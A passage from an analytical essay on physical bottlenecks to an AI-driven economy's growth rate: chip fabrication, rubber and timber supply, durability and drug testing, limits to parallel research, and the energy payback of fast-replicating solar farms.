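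These calculations assume the economy already has enough fabs and lithography machines for its rate of growth, and the reader's objection is strongest before that point. Chip production could expand too slowly for several years, even if the delays did little harm afterwards. The shortage might also appear late, as the reader suggested, because the economy could first divert chips from phones, cars and games consoles. After several doublings, those chips would be too few to help. But this would be a delay in getting the right mix of industries, like the one Binder finds for electricity. If robots can copy a polishing plant or a fab, the fourth doubling would not be inherently harder than the first.

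Another commenter pointed out that it might be hard to build many more EUV machines quickly, but much easier to make more chips of older kinds. Older chips are a better substitute than they might seem. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, an AI processor from 2020, without EUV. The A100 performs about 312 trillion calculations a second at a common level of precision and uses 400 watts. The H100, from 2022, is almost the same size and was among the first AI processors to need EUV. It performs about 990 trillion and uses 700 watts. Without EUV, an economy would need about three times as many processors and almost twice as much electricity to do the same work. Part of the difference comes from better design, which chipmakers could apply to older chips too.

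However, customers still wait months for older chips. Europractice's *MPW Run Schedule 2026* (2025), a timetable for customers who share wafers at TSMC, allows 82 days between tape-out, when the finished design goes to manufacturing, and the estimated shipment of a 28 nm chip. Europractice's *TSMC Run Schedule 2026* (2026) allows 85 days for a 16 nm chip, and either may take up to three weeks longer. A 7 nm chip can take longer to make without EUV than with it, because the fab needs several exposures to form the finest patterns. An ASML executive told Semiconductor Engineering that EUV could save at least a month at 7 nm, though ASML has a commercial interest in that claim.

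If the economy doubles every year, an extra month raises the effective cost by about 6%, so an economy short of EUV machines could fall back on older chips and lose little. If it doubles every three weeks, the extra month multiplies the effective cost by 2.7, on top of the threefold increase in the number of processors. That would still be cheaper than waiting a year for an EUV machine if the economy had none to spare. The older lithography machines also take time to make, and many of them use lenses from Zeiss, but Nikon and Canon make such machines too, so their supply doesn't depend on a single company.

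## Materials that come from living things

Growth from a seed or a cell looks like the clearest example of serial time. Heat makes concrete harden sooner, and pipes can draw the warmth out of a dam, but nobody has found a comparable way to speed up a tree's growth. Planting more trees produces more wood, but not sooner. Unlike whisky, some materials from living things also go into the vehicles, buildings and packaging that an automated economy would use.

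Growing time delays only a rubber tree's first harvest. A tree is ready for tapping five to seven years after planting, when its trunk measures 50 cm around, according to EBSCO's *Natural rubber*. Tappers then cut a sliver of bark every few days and collect the latex that runs out, and they can keep tapping the tree for about 25 years. A hectare yields 1.5 to 3 tonnes a year, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Natural rubber cultivation*. As with whisky, staggered planting can meet any steady demand, so the growing time is a problem only when demand rises faster than growers foresaw.

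### What a six-year wait would cost

If rubber use doubled every year along with the rest of the economy, growers would have to plant now for demand 64 times as large in six years. The world produces roughly 14 million tonnes of natural rubber a year. At two tonnes a hectare, producing 64 times as much would take about 450 million hectares of wet tropical land, slightly more than the area of the European Union. Stockpiles couldn't make up the shortfall, because the world would use about 90 times its present yearly consumption over those six years.

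If land were no obstacle, the wait for natural rubber would only slightly slow an economy that doubles every twelve months. At around $2,000 a tonne, the world's natural rubber is worth about $28 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of what the world invests. By the earlier formula for a slow part in a fast economy, an item with that share and a six-year wait would lengthen a doubling time of twelve months to about twelve and a half. It would lengthen a doubling time of three months to seven months, and one of three weeks to more than five months. These figures assume that nothing can replace the rubber.

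### What synthetic rubber can replace

Factories make synthetic rubber from simple chemicals, and the main reaction takes about half a day. Some synthetic rubbers work better than natural rubber in hoses and seals because they resist oil.

Natural rubber is harder to replace in tyres, which flex and heat up under load, because it resists tearing better and heats up less than synthetic rubber. *Fast Facts Sustainable Natural Rubber* (2025), from the American tyre makers' association (USTMA), says that all tyres need natural rubber for durability, and that aircraft treads consist almost entirely of it because synthetic rubber can't do the job. The association is campaigning for a domestic supply, so it has a reason to stress the need, but Purdue University's *Reading 22* also says that synthetic rubbers have never been as tough in hard-use tyres. An automated economy could manage with few aircraft,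 but its mines and building sites would need heavy trucks.

### The American rubber shortage of 1942

In early 1942, Japan overran the plantations of Southeast Asia and cut off 97% of the American supply of natural rubber, so the United States had to find out quickly how far synthetic rubber could replace it. The country had consumed 781,000 long tons of rubber in 1941 (a long ton is 1,016 kg), according to Field's *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (2025). The American stockpile peaked at 634,000 long tons in April 1942, less than ten months' supply at that rate. Synthetic rubber could not fill the gap at first, because American output had been barely 8,000 tonnes in 1941 and most of that was unsuitable for tyres, according to ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008).

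The government had been slow to prepare. *Synthetic Rubber*, Solo's 1958 study for the US Senate, found that military and political leaders had apparently given no thought to a synthetic substitute in 1939. In August 1940, companies brought the government plans for plants that could make 100,000 tons a year, according to *Technical Reports and Standards*. But Field recounts that Jesse Jones, the official who controlled the money, balked at paying for much more than small experimental plants.

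After the attack on Pearl Harbor, the government financed full-scale plants, and the first rubber from the new programme appeared in May 1942, according to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*. One large plant in West Virginia shipped its first rubber in March 1943, seven months after work began on its polymer units. At the peak, nearly 7,000 men were building it around the clock. The teaching website PSLC gives the national output of GR-S, the programme's main type of rubber:

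| Year | GR-S output (tons) | Multiple of the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 |

By 1945, the country was making almost as much GR-S as the natural rubber it had used in 1941. Denain and Rivière's estimate of four years to build this industry roughly fits the time from the plans of August 1940 to the end of 1944, but the first sixteen months of that came before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Even in wartime, growth fell short of expectations. Time's *Science Post Baruch Report* had forecast more than a million tons of synthetic rubber for 1944.

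The country still needed rubber from trees. According to Field, manufacturers had to blend synthetic rubber with natural rubber in almost all products and couldn't use synthetic at all in some. Imports from 1942 to 1945 totaled only 583,000 long tons, and by the end of 1944 the stockpile was down to 94,000. Without extra shipments from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, the stockpile would have run out that year.

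Even so, the programme greatly reduced the need for natural rubber. The stockpile and imports together could have supplied at most about 420,000 long tons a year between April 1942 and the end of 1944, so the country fought most of the war on little more than half the natural rubber it had used in 1941.

Other plants could also have shortened the wait. Field argues that the government should have funded guayule much earlier. Guayule is a desert shrub that contains rubber, and growers can harvest it after a few years. During the war, the Soviet Union grew a dandelion for its rubber. The dandelion can be ready within a year, though it yields much less per hectare.

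In the 1950s, chemists learned to make polyisoprene with nearly the same molecular structure as natural rubber, and companies have sold it since about 1960. The synthetic version usually costs more and is somewhat weaker before curing, which helps explain why natural rubber still makes up almost half of the rubber people use. A moderately higher price would matter little to an economy that would otherwise have to plant 64 trees for every one it could use today.

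An AI-driven economy could also use worse tyres than today's. In 1940, tyres made entirely from reclaimed rubber lasted less than half the 25,000 to 30,000 miles of ordinary ones, according to Field. A truck driving 200 miles a day would wear out a 12,000-mile tyre in two months. Robots could replace the worn tyres, but this would use more rubber and lose some working time.

### Timber and crops

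Most timber takes longer to grow than rubber. Eucalyptus on a fast plantation is ready for pulping after six or seven years, while pine for sawing often needs about 25. But existing forests hold roughly 550 billion cubic metres of wood, and people cut about 4 billion a year. If nothing grew back, this stock would last almost 140 years at the present rate, but less than seven if wood use doubled every year.

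An automated economy could therefore start with wood but couldn't keep expanding with it for long. Wood's industrial uses include concrete moulds, pallets, boxes, utility poles and paper. Steel or plastic can replace it in most of these uses, and builders already use steel moulds and poles.

Crops grow much faster than trees. Maize takes about four months, in which time an economy that doubles every year grows by 26%, one that doubles every three months grows 2.5-fold, and one that doubles every three weeks grows 56-fold. Factories use starch in paper and glue, cotton in cloth, and vegetable oils in soap and lubricants. Oil refineries and chemical plants can supply substitutes for most of these. Crops can also substitute for petroleum. During the Second World War, American factories made some of their synthetic rubber from alcohol, much of it distilled from grain.

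Military planners once worried about several other materials that come from living things. Five of the fourteen entries on a 1940 list of strategic materials, which Field reproduces, came from plants or animals: rubber, silk, manila fibre for mooring ropes, coconut-shell charcoal for gas masks, and quinine for malaria. Nylon soon replaced silk in parachutes and later took over much of the rope market. Manufacturers can make filter charcoal from coal, and armies began using synthetic malaria drugs during the war. Rubber has proved the hardest of the five to replace.

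### Binder's forestry test

Wood has a surprisingly large effect in Binder's growth model. Binder normally allows 90 days for forestry, the time needed to cut and mill standing trees, and 60 days for agriculture. He assumes that advanced AI could shorten these times by only 20%, compared with two-thirds for most other production. He then tried a 365-day biological cycle for forestry.

This lowered Binder's combined-recipe growth rates by 0.15 to 0.45 a year. He calculates those rates by letting producers choose the cheapest methods from the American economies of 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017 for goods that are comparable across the years. His main results range from 1.12 to 1.84 a year, depending on which goods he compares and what other savings he assumes. He doesn't say which reduction belongs to which rate. If the smallest reduction applied to the slowest rate, the doubling time would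 rise from 7.4 months to 8.6. If the largest applied to the fastest, it would rise from 4.5 months to 6.

Part of the reason is that inputs take up much of an economy's output, so a small percentage rise in their cost reduces what is left for expansion by a larger percentage. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year (the numbers here are invented). It uses 55 as inputs and 10 to replace worn-out equipment, leaving 35 for expansion, and it grows at a rate of 1.7 a year. Wood accounts for 2 of the 55 units.

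Lengthening the forestry cycle from 90 days to 365 adds nine months. An economy growing at 1.5 a year triples in that time, so the effective cost of wood rises from 2 units to 6. That leaves 31 units for expansion instead of 35, which reduces the growth rate by 11%, to about 1.5, even though the wood used is worth only 2% of output.

The model also fixes the proportions of inputs, so producers can't avoid using the wood, and its supply has to keep up with that of steel. They can choose among methods from five different years, but this helps only a little, because a producer who uses a 1947 method has to use all its inputs, including any wooden boxes and paper.

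Real producers would have more freedom. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that manufacturers facing scarce minerals would have many opportunities to economise or substitute cheaper materials. The same applies to wood. In the example above, any substitute that cost less than three times as much would be better than waiting.

A year is also too short to grow timber. An economy growing at a continuous rate of 1.5 a year would become about 8,000 times as large in the six years it waited for its trees, so hardly anyone would plant them. Binder's test is therefore better evidence of how sensitive his model is to a delay in a common input than of how much forests would slow growth.

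### Drugs made by living cells

Manufacturers make many biological drugs, such as antibodies, by growing animal cells in tanks. A batch starts from a small frozen vial of cells, which typically double about once a day. If a vial holds 10 million cells and a 10,000-litre tank needs 5 trillion to start, the cells have to double about 19 times, which takes nearly three weeks. The cells then produce the drug for perhaps two weeks, followed by purification and quality checks.

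Binder allows 30 to 60 days for cell cultures and assumes that AI wouldn't shorten this. That may be too cautious, since a manufacturer could freeze larger starting batches of cells. It could also keep one culture alive for weeks and draw off the drug continuously, so the cells would need time to multiply only at the start. Clinical trials of a new drug take far longer, but that time is spent on testing rather than production.

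Antibodies are for patients, whose number would not double whenever the number of robots did. If machines needed antibodies, a 60-day wait would be a heavy delay, because an economy that doubled every three weeks would grow about sevenfold in that time. People's demand for food, cotton clothes and wooden furniture would not double with the number of robots either. Industry does use bacteria and yeasts to make some chemicals, but these microbes can double within hours.

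Rubber for heavy tyres is therefore the material from living things that would be hardest for the replication loop to do without, but existing plantations could supply it at first. Suppose the loop initially needed 5% of the world's natural rubber, with the rest going into private cars and other consumer goods. Diverting all of it to the loop would allow a twentyfold expansion. That expansion would take more than four years if the economy doubled every year, 13 months if it doubled every three months, and 13 weeks if it doubled every three weeks. If builders could put up a polyisoprene plant in seven months, as they did in West Virginia, they would finish in time in the first two cases. In the third, the economy would run short of rubber, but the delay would come from building the factory rather than growing trees.

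## Testing and redesigning products

Many ways to avoid waiting for a slow material involve replacing it with something else, such as fast-setting cement, synthetic rubber or an older type of chip. Someone then has to test whether the new product lasts. A factory can check each tyre made to a proven recipe in minutes, with an X-ray and a spin on a test wheel, but a tyre made from a new rubber may need months on the road before anyone knows how it wears.

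### Copying and redesigning

A manufacturer that copies a proven design only has to check that each copy matches it. Workers or robots measure the parts, fill the pipes with water under pressure and run the machine for a while. These checks usually take a few minutes to a few days. If the manufacturer changes the design, it also has to find out whether the changed product will keep working, which may take a long test.

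Small changes can be risky when a product is complicated. *Innovation Complexity Tradeoff* (2025), a paper on growth theory, points out that chipmakers copy their successful factories exactly, in case a choice that seemed incidental turns out to be essential. Exact copying isn't always possible, because a new site may have different water or suppliers, and an economy that replaces its workers with robots has to redesign some equipment before it has a working version to copy.

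After that, the economy can keep growing at a steady rate by copying what it already has. Binder's *AI industrial takeoff* estimates a doubling time of about a year, assuming today's technology and no further inventions. To double in months or weeks, the economy needs better machines and methods, and each improvement may need a test. Slow tests therefore do much more to limit how quickly growth can accelerate than how fast the economy can copy itself.

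As an example with invented numbers, suppose an economy doubles every year at first, and each round of redesign and testing raises its growth rate by 20%. If each round has to finish before the next begins, the economy needs 16 rounds in a row to reach a doubling time of three weeks.

| Length of a round | Time to reach a three-week doubling | Growth of the economy on the way |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 7 months | 10-fold |
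| One month | 16 months | 160-fold |
| Three months | 4 years | 4-million-fold |
| One year | 16 years | about 10²⁶-fold |

The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries only about 9,000 times as much energy as people use. Unless machines could run on far less energy, the economies in the last two rows would need more than that before their doubling time fell to three weeks. If the improvements were larger, and each round doubled the growth rate, five rounds would be enough.

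### Why durability tests take so long

An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a new pump moves enough water, but finding out whether it will last ten years is harder because the damage that causes failure builds up slowly.

Creep is the gradual stretching of a material under a steady load, and it mostly affects hot metal, such as turbine blades and steam pipes. Power companies often expect the steel in a boiler to last 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years. Engineers shorten the test by making the steel hotter than it will be in use. By a common rule, the Larson-Miller relation, the quantity

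T × (20 + log t)

stays the same for a given load, where T is the absolute temperature, t is the number of hours until the steel breaks, and the logarithm is to base ten. A steel that lasts 100,000 hours at 550 °C should then last about 3,700 hours at 600 °C and about 200 hours at 650 °C, so a test of eight days can stand for eleven years.

Fatigue is the growth of cracks under repeated loads, each too small to break the part on its own. Engineers can shorten fatigue tests by applying the loads more often. A machine that pulls on a sample 50 times a second completes ten million cycles in 56 hours, and an ultrasonic machine running at 20,000 cycles a second needs about eight minutes. But at that speed the sample may heat up, and air and salt have much less time to corrode the crack than they would in use.

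Testing products under heavier loads also saves time. *Likelihood-Based Regression for Weibull Accelerated Life Testing Model Under Censored Data* (2026) describes an inverse power law for stresses other than heat, in which a product's life is inversely proportional to some power of the stress. For ball bearings the power is three, so doubling the load cuts their life to an eighth.

Corrosion, the chemical attack of water, oxygen and salt on metal, is harder to speed up. A common test sprays samples with warm salt water for weeks, but the metals that do best in the test don't always do best outdoors, where metal dries between showers and may form protective layers. Car makers therefore alternate salt, damp and dry air, which gives more realistic results but takes longer.

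Testing more copies at once helps with some failures but not others. If parts fail at random, running a thousand of them for 1,000 hours gives a million hours of operating data. If none fails, the true failure rate is very probably below three per million hours, or about 2.6% a year. But if every part wears out after about 20,000 hours, a 1,000-hour test won't reveal the problem, even with a million parts. Unless the wear can be sped up, a test that detects it has a serial time of about 20,000 hours.

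### Ageing by heat

For electronics, engineers often speed up the wear with heat, using the Arrhenius equation that describes how cement hardens. Comparing the reaction rates at two temperatures gives

speed-up = exp[(E / k) × (1 / T_use − 1 / T_test)]

where the temperatures are absolute and k is Boltzmann's constant, 0.0000862 electronvolts (eV) per degree. E is the activation energy, the minimum energy needed to start the process that causes the failure. *The High Voltage Splitter board for the JUNO SPMT system* (2025) describes the use of this method on circuit boards for a neutrino detector.

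Suppose the activation energy is 0.7 eV, a figure engineers often use for chips, and a chip runs at 55 °C (328 K) in use and 125 °C (398 K) in the test. E / k is then about 8,120 K, and 1/328 − 1/398 is 0.000536, so the speed-up is exp(4.35), or about 78. A 1,000-hour test therefore represents about 78,000 hours of use, or almost nine years.

The test itself takes six weeks. In that time, an economy that doubles every year grows by 8%, one that doubles every three months grows by 37%, and one that doubles every three weeks grows about fourfold. In the last case, engineers might use a hotter oven to shorten the test. By the same formula, 300 hours at 150 °C would cause as much ageing as 1,000 hours at 125 °C, provided that nothing melted or softened.

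Many products last too long for testers to wait for them to fail in ordinary use. LED lamps, for example, can last more than 60,000 hours, or nearly seven years, so few fail during a study. *Gamma Process Degradation Modeling and Performance-Driven Opportunistic Maintenance Optimization* (2026) therefore uses heat tests to estimate how LEDs age.

The result depends heavily on the activation energy. If the true value were 0.5 eV instead of 0.7, the speed-up would be only 22, and the 1,000 hours would be equivalent to two and a half years. Engineers measure the activation energy by ageing parts at several temperatures and fitting a line to the results, but the cooler tests are slow. At 0.7 eV, parts that fail after 1,000 hours at 125 °C last about 2,900 hours at 105 °C and 9,800 hours, or more than thirteen months, at 85 °C. Heat therefore saves much less time when a product is really new than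 when engineers already know how it fails.

### When an accelerated test misleads

The method assumes that heat only speeds up the failure that would have happened anyway, but heat sometimes causes a different one. Chen, Li and Zio (2026), in *Reliability Modeling of Single-Sided Aluminized Polyimide Films during Storage*, studied a plastic film, thinly coated with aluminium, that degrades by a different mechanism above a threshold temperature. Engineers can't simply use results from above that temperature to predict how the film will degrade over years of storage below it.

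According to *Bayesian modeling of predictive stability under generalized Arrhenius non-linear kinetics* (2026), keeping the hottest measurements may bias the prediction if the reaction mechanism changes, but leaving them out gives analysts fewer data and a less certain answer. The paper's method allows the reaction rate to depart from the Arrhenius equation at each temperature by an amount that the analyst sets beforehand.

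An oven test can also miss a weakness. Suppose a chip has a second way of failing, with an activation energy of only 0.3 eV, that would end its life after three years at 55 °C. Heating the chip to 125 °C speeds up this failure only 6.5 times, so it would take about 4,000 hours to appear. The chip would pass the 1,000-hour test and then fail after three years, although the test was supposed to represent almost nine years of use.

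Some high-chromium boiler steels looked strong in short creep tests but weakened after ten thousand hours or more, as coarse particles slowly replaced the fine ones that had strengthened the metal.

Even a test for the right kind of damage can mislead. A test cabin for de Havilland's Comet, the first jet airliner, survived more than 15,000 pressurisations, but two Comets broke up in flight in 1954 after 1,290 and 900 flights. Engineers had earlier pressurised the test cabin to twice its working pressure to prove its strength, which squeezed the metal around the windows in a way that delayed cracking. A simulation or an AI system that accounted for this effect could have shown that the test was misleading. But engineers can't choose the right test for an effect nobody has thought of, so they first learn of it from ordinary use.

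### Drug trials

For drugs, the slow process happens in the human body. Companies usually test a new drug for safety on a few dozen people, then try it on a few hundred patients, and then on hundreds or thousands more. The trials often take six years or longer in total, and much of that time goes to recruitment, paperwork and analysis.

Enrolling more patients can shorten a trial that counts random events. If researchers need to observe 500 heart attacks, and 2% of patients have one each year, a trial with 5,000 patients will take five years and one with 25,000 will take one year. But a one-year trial can't reveal harm that takes three years to develop, however many patients it enrolls. During the pandemic, Pfizer gave its vaccine or a placebo to more than 40,000 volunteers, and American regulators still wanted at least half of them observed for about two months after their last dose.

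Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, says it took about 18 months to get from a biological target to a molecule for treating a lung disease. The early human trials then took more than three years, although patients in the second-stage trial took the drug for only twelve weeks. AI seems to have shortened the design work, and most of the trial time was spent on things other than waiting for the drug to act. As with antibodies, none of this would slow the replication loop.

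### Trammell's argument about parallel research

An economy with millions of AI researchers could work on many designs at once, but Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues that their progress would still have a speed limit. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) starts from the difference between producing goods and producing ideas. An economy that doubles its labour, capital and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. If it doubles its research teams, two teams might write the same paper, and the second copy is worth almost nothing.

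His example is a factory that makes robots. Adding any number of today's engineers won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times.

The usual models of research don't contain such a limit. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper that Trammell co-wrote, give a common version:

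rate of progress = L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers help when they work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and one team needs two years to double the factory's productivity, the formula implies that about 11 billion such teams could do it in ten minutes. In this model, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but research can reach any speed with enough of them.

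Trammell adds another input, "parallelization technology", meaning whatever lets people or machines divide up research, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the factory's production line would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If P is the amount of research that this technology can support, the effective amount of research is the smaller of L and P. Trammell thinks P has usually been larger than L, so past data on research would be of little help in predicting what happens when L suddenly becomes much larger.

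Progress after automation then depends on how fast P grows, and he distinguishes three cases:

- If it grows at least as fast as the supply of research labour, the usual models are right and progress accelerates as they predict.
- If it grows more slowly than research labour but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively, but later.
- If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

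Even the last case would not protect anyone from an economy that doubles every year, since copying alone could produce that.

Trammell applies the argument mainly to AI research. Some computations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips can run more experiments but can't shorten each one. Trying every possible model at once wouldn't be feasible, because even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2 to the power of ten trillion combinations, far too many to store.

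He claims only that such limits help determine whether and when an intelligence explosion happens, not that they will prevent or even delay one. Better tools could make redesigning the factory much faster, so today's limit isn't a law of physics. AIs doing research can share code and results without years of training, which might allow a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. They could also become more capable individually, or be made to think in more varied ways than a human team.

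He also says that hardly anyone has studied how large P is or how fast it grows. He suggests, among other things, giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. That would show when additional agents start to duplicate one another's work, but not how many rounds of physical testing a better furnace needs. The history of furnaces might be more useful for that, because engineers could have found independent improvements at the same time, but had to find improvements one by one when each relied on the one before.

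Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about speed in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks don't change this if automation spreads to more tasks fast enough. But automating a task doesn't necessarily shorten it. For example, a robot can run a creep test without human help, but the steel takes just as long to stretch.

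### Getting by with less testing

How much AI can speed up redesign depends on how much of the work consists of waiting. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to research, gives the answer. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / (1 − f + f / S)

times as fast. In Duraisamy's example, making 40% of the work 90 times as fast speeds up the whole by only about 65%. He notes that this is a simplification, since the bottlenecks may themselves change. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, likewise makes the effect depend on the share of tasks that AI does, how well it does them and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. If a redesign now takes five months of thinking and seven of testing, perfect AI engineers would still need seven months. Any further gain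 has to come from the tests.

Simulation can replace some physical tests. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992 and relies on computer models and smaller experiments to judge whether its weapons would still work. It can do this partly because it has records from more than a thousand earlier tests and has mostly kept to designs it had already tested. A simulation of something new is only as accurate as the physics that engineers put into it. *SAGE* (2026), for example, simulates how batteries age on a power grid. When its developers entered an activation energy of 53.0 kilojoules per mole for ageing in storage, the simulated data yielded 52.9. This confirms that the software works, but the original value had to come from outside the simulation.

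Testing many variants at once saves even more time when there are few choices. If engineers test ten yes-or-no decisions one after another, at six weeks per test, they need 60 weeks. They could instead build all 1,024 combinations and finish in six weeks. With 30 decisions there would be about a billion combinations, so they would have to work in stages or guess which combinations were worth building.

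Machine learning can also allow some tests to end early. In 2020, researchers at Stanford, MIT and the Toyota Research Institute used it to predict how long a battery would last from its first 100 charging cycles. They compared 224 ways of charging batteries in 16 days, where testing them all to the end would have taken more than 500 days. Part of the saving came from choosing which batteries to test, but the predictions also shortened the tests themselves. The predictions depended on data from batteries that the researchers had already run until they failed, and they were for a kind of failure that the researchers knew well.

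It is unknown whether today's much stronger AI systems can do this across industry. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report no direct evidence on how far slow processes could hold back AI progress. They also think even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments and supply chains take time.

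Machines would not need to last as long in a fast-growing economy. If capital doubles every year, a machine's output next year is worth half as much as its output now, and the year after that a quarter as much. A pump that wears out after five years would provide 97% of the value of one that lasts forever. The table shows how long a machine has to work to provide 95% of that value, and how long engineers would need to test it if heat sped up its ageing 78 times, as in the chip example.

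| Doubling time | Working life needed | Length of the test |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.3 years | 20 days |
| Three months | 13 months | 5 days |
| Three weeks | 13 weeks | 28 hours |

In every row the economy grows by only 4% during the test, because the life a machine needs shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. Testing for a thirty-year guarantee would take almost five months at the same speed-up, but few buyers would need such a long guarantee. Solar panels are an obvious candidate for a shorter life. If engineers could speed up ageing only tenfold, the economy would grow by 35% during each test. If they couldn't speed it up at all, the economy would grow twentyfold.

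Builders could also put a new machine to work while the test was still running. If a new type of pump has a hidden flaw that breaks it after two years, and the number of these pumps doubles every year, three-quarters of them will be less than two years old when the first ones break. That leaves time to repair or replace most of them. This would be reckless with a pressure vessel or a dam, where one failure can destroy far more than the part that failed. In those cases, builders can keep copying the old design until the new one has passed its tests. An untested design ties up hardly any capital, unlike a factory waiting to be commissioned, and the economy keeps growing at its old rate in the meantime.

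## How short the whole replication cycle could become

Companies designed most of today's equipment to be cheap to buy or to last. Even if engineers redesigned all of it to multiply as fast as possible, some waiting would remain. The fourth part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the most detailed estimate of that wait, but it covers only electricity supply. Binder chose electricity because energy production has the longest payback time of any sector he examined. In an economy that ran on today's solar farms, the power sector would have a payback time of 1.6 years, and the whole economy would take at least 17 months to double.

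### A solar farm built to last one year

The energy payback time of a power source is how long it takes to produce the energy used to build it. A panel that took 100 megajoules (MJ) to make and produces 10 MJ a day has a payback time of ten days. Even if energy were the only constraint and all of it went into making more panels, their number could grow no faster than 1/10 per day, doubling in about a week.

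Today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mostly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designs a panel to last one year. It is a plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so well that each layer can be half a micrometre thick. A square metre weighs about 100 grams and takes about 4.1 MJ to make. At a sunny site it would average 40 watts over day and night, so it would generate that much energy in 28 hours.

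Most of the energy needed to build a solar farm goes into parts other than the panels. If the farm stores power for the night and sends it 1,000 km, making the panels takes 1.8 days of the farm's output, the batteries 2.0 days, and the cables, converters and transmission line 6.6 days, for a total of 10.4 days. A system that used its power on site would need only 4.3 days.

Better chemistry could reduce these figures, but thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal or oil into plastic. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum. If every material in the 1,000 km system took only the minimum energy, the payback time would still be 3.4 days. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but considers a payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over many different materials.

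### Delays along the supply chain

A payback time of 10.4 days allows a growth rate of 35 a year, or a doubling every seven days. But a smelter uses energy days before the finished solar farm produces any. Binder estimates this delay for each step in the supply chain, including the time taken by every later step. The average delay, weighted by energy, is 2.4 days, which lowers the growth rate from 35 to 29 a year. The delay equation for a single kind of machine gives the same answer.

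Refining copper and nickel takes a week, longer than any other step, but those metals account for so little of the system's energy that it adds only about a quarter of a day to the average. Installation matters more because every component has to go through it. Binder allows one day for laying panels and two for installing and charging batteries. Part of that time is spent waiting for sunrise, since a solar farm finished at sunset produces nothing until morning, however many robots built it. The allowance may be slightly generous, because robots could connect the panels in strips, and strips laid during the day would start producing at once.

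All this assumes that the factories stand next to one another and that materials never wait between them. In practice materials have to be loaded, moved and stored, and most would be transferred two or three times on the way from the mine to the solar farm. If each transfer took three days, transfers would add six to nine days, several times as long as the processing takes. By the delay equation, the doubling time would rise from about nine days to between twelve and thirteen. With ten days per transfer, it would be about 19 days. Binder expects good planning could cut most transfers to less than a day, but he accepts that some raw materials would have to travel further. Iron ore shipped from Australia to China, for example, spends around two weeks at sea.

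Delays reduce growth more for faster designs. A solar farm with no batteries and no transmission line would generate as much energy as was used to build it in 1.7 days, which would allow a growth rate of 210 a year. An average lag of 1.8 days would cut that rate to 109 a year.

### Counting the factories

The plants that make the panels and cables also take energy to build. Today this adds little to the energy used per product, because it is spread over decades of output. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, most plants are only a few weeks old, so the energy is spread over much less output.

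Binder therefore gives each plant a break-even time, which is how long it must run before the energy that has passed through it equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 million MJ to build and handles 62 million MJ a year, so it breaks even after about 16 days. If the economy grows at a rate g, the average age of its plants is 1/g. At g = 0.05 per day that is 20 days, and building the cell then adds 16/20, or 80%, to the energy needed to make its aluminium.

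Adding up all 36 processes that the 1,000 km system requires gives

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g

The 154 comes from multiplying each process's share of the 10.4 days by its break-even time and adding up the results. The growth rate g can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, so its maximum satisfies g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1. This gives g = 0.054 per day, or about 20 a year. The payback time is then 18.7 days instead of 10.4.

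Equipment that is expensive to build makes up a larger share of this sum than of output. The fab that makes silicon switches for the power converters uses about 1% of the direct energy but accounts for 11% of the 154, because it takes 151 days to break even.

| What the estimate includes | Highest growth rate per year | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The solar system alone | 35 | 7 days |
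| The solar system and supply-chain delays | 29 | 9 days |
| The solar system and the factories, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
| The solar system, the factories and all delays except transport | 16 | 16 days |

The last row depends on how quickly robots could build the factories. Binder used an AI model's estimates of two to three weeks for most plants and up to five weeks for the hottest, including the time to heat their linings. Nobody has built a factory that fast. The quickest Chinese projects take six to nine months.

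Slower construction would lengthen the doubling time less than one might expect. If every plant took six months to build, with its energy use spread evenly over that time, the same equation gives a doubling time of about 33 days. If every plant took a year, it would be about 51 days. Binder also assumes plants that are less capital-intensive than real ones. He calculates that with factories as capital-intensive as today's, the system would double in 32 days before any delays. Adding six months of construction raises that to about two months. These are rough calculations, but they suggest that electricity supply could double within a few months even if robots built factories no faster than Chinese firms do now.

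### What the energy estimate leaves out

An economy can't grow faster than its slowest essential sector, so a power supply that can expand quickly removes only one obstacle. In Binder's own model, with today's production methods and round-the-clock operation, making all energy free would raise the maximum growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, shortening the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Doubling in weeks would require a redesign in every major industry as drastic as the plastic solar panel.

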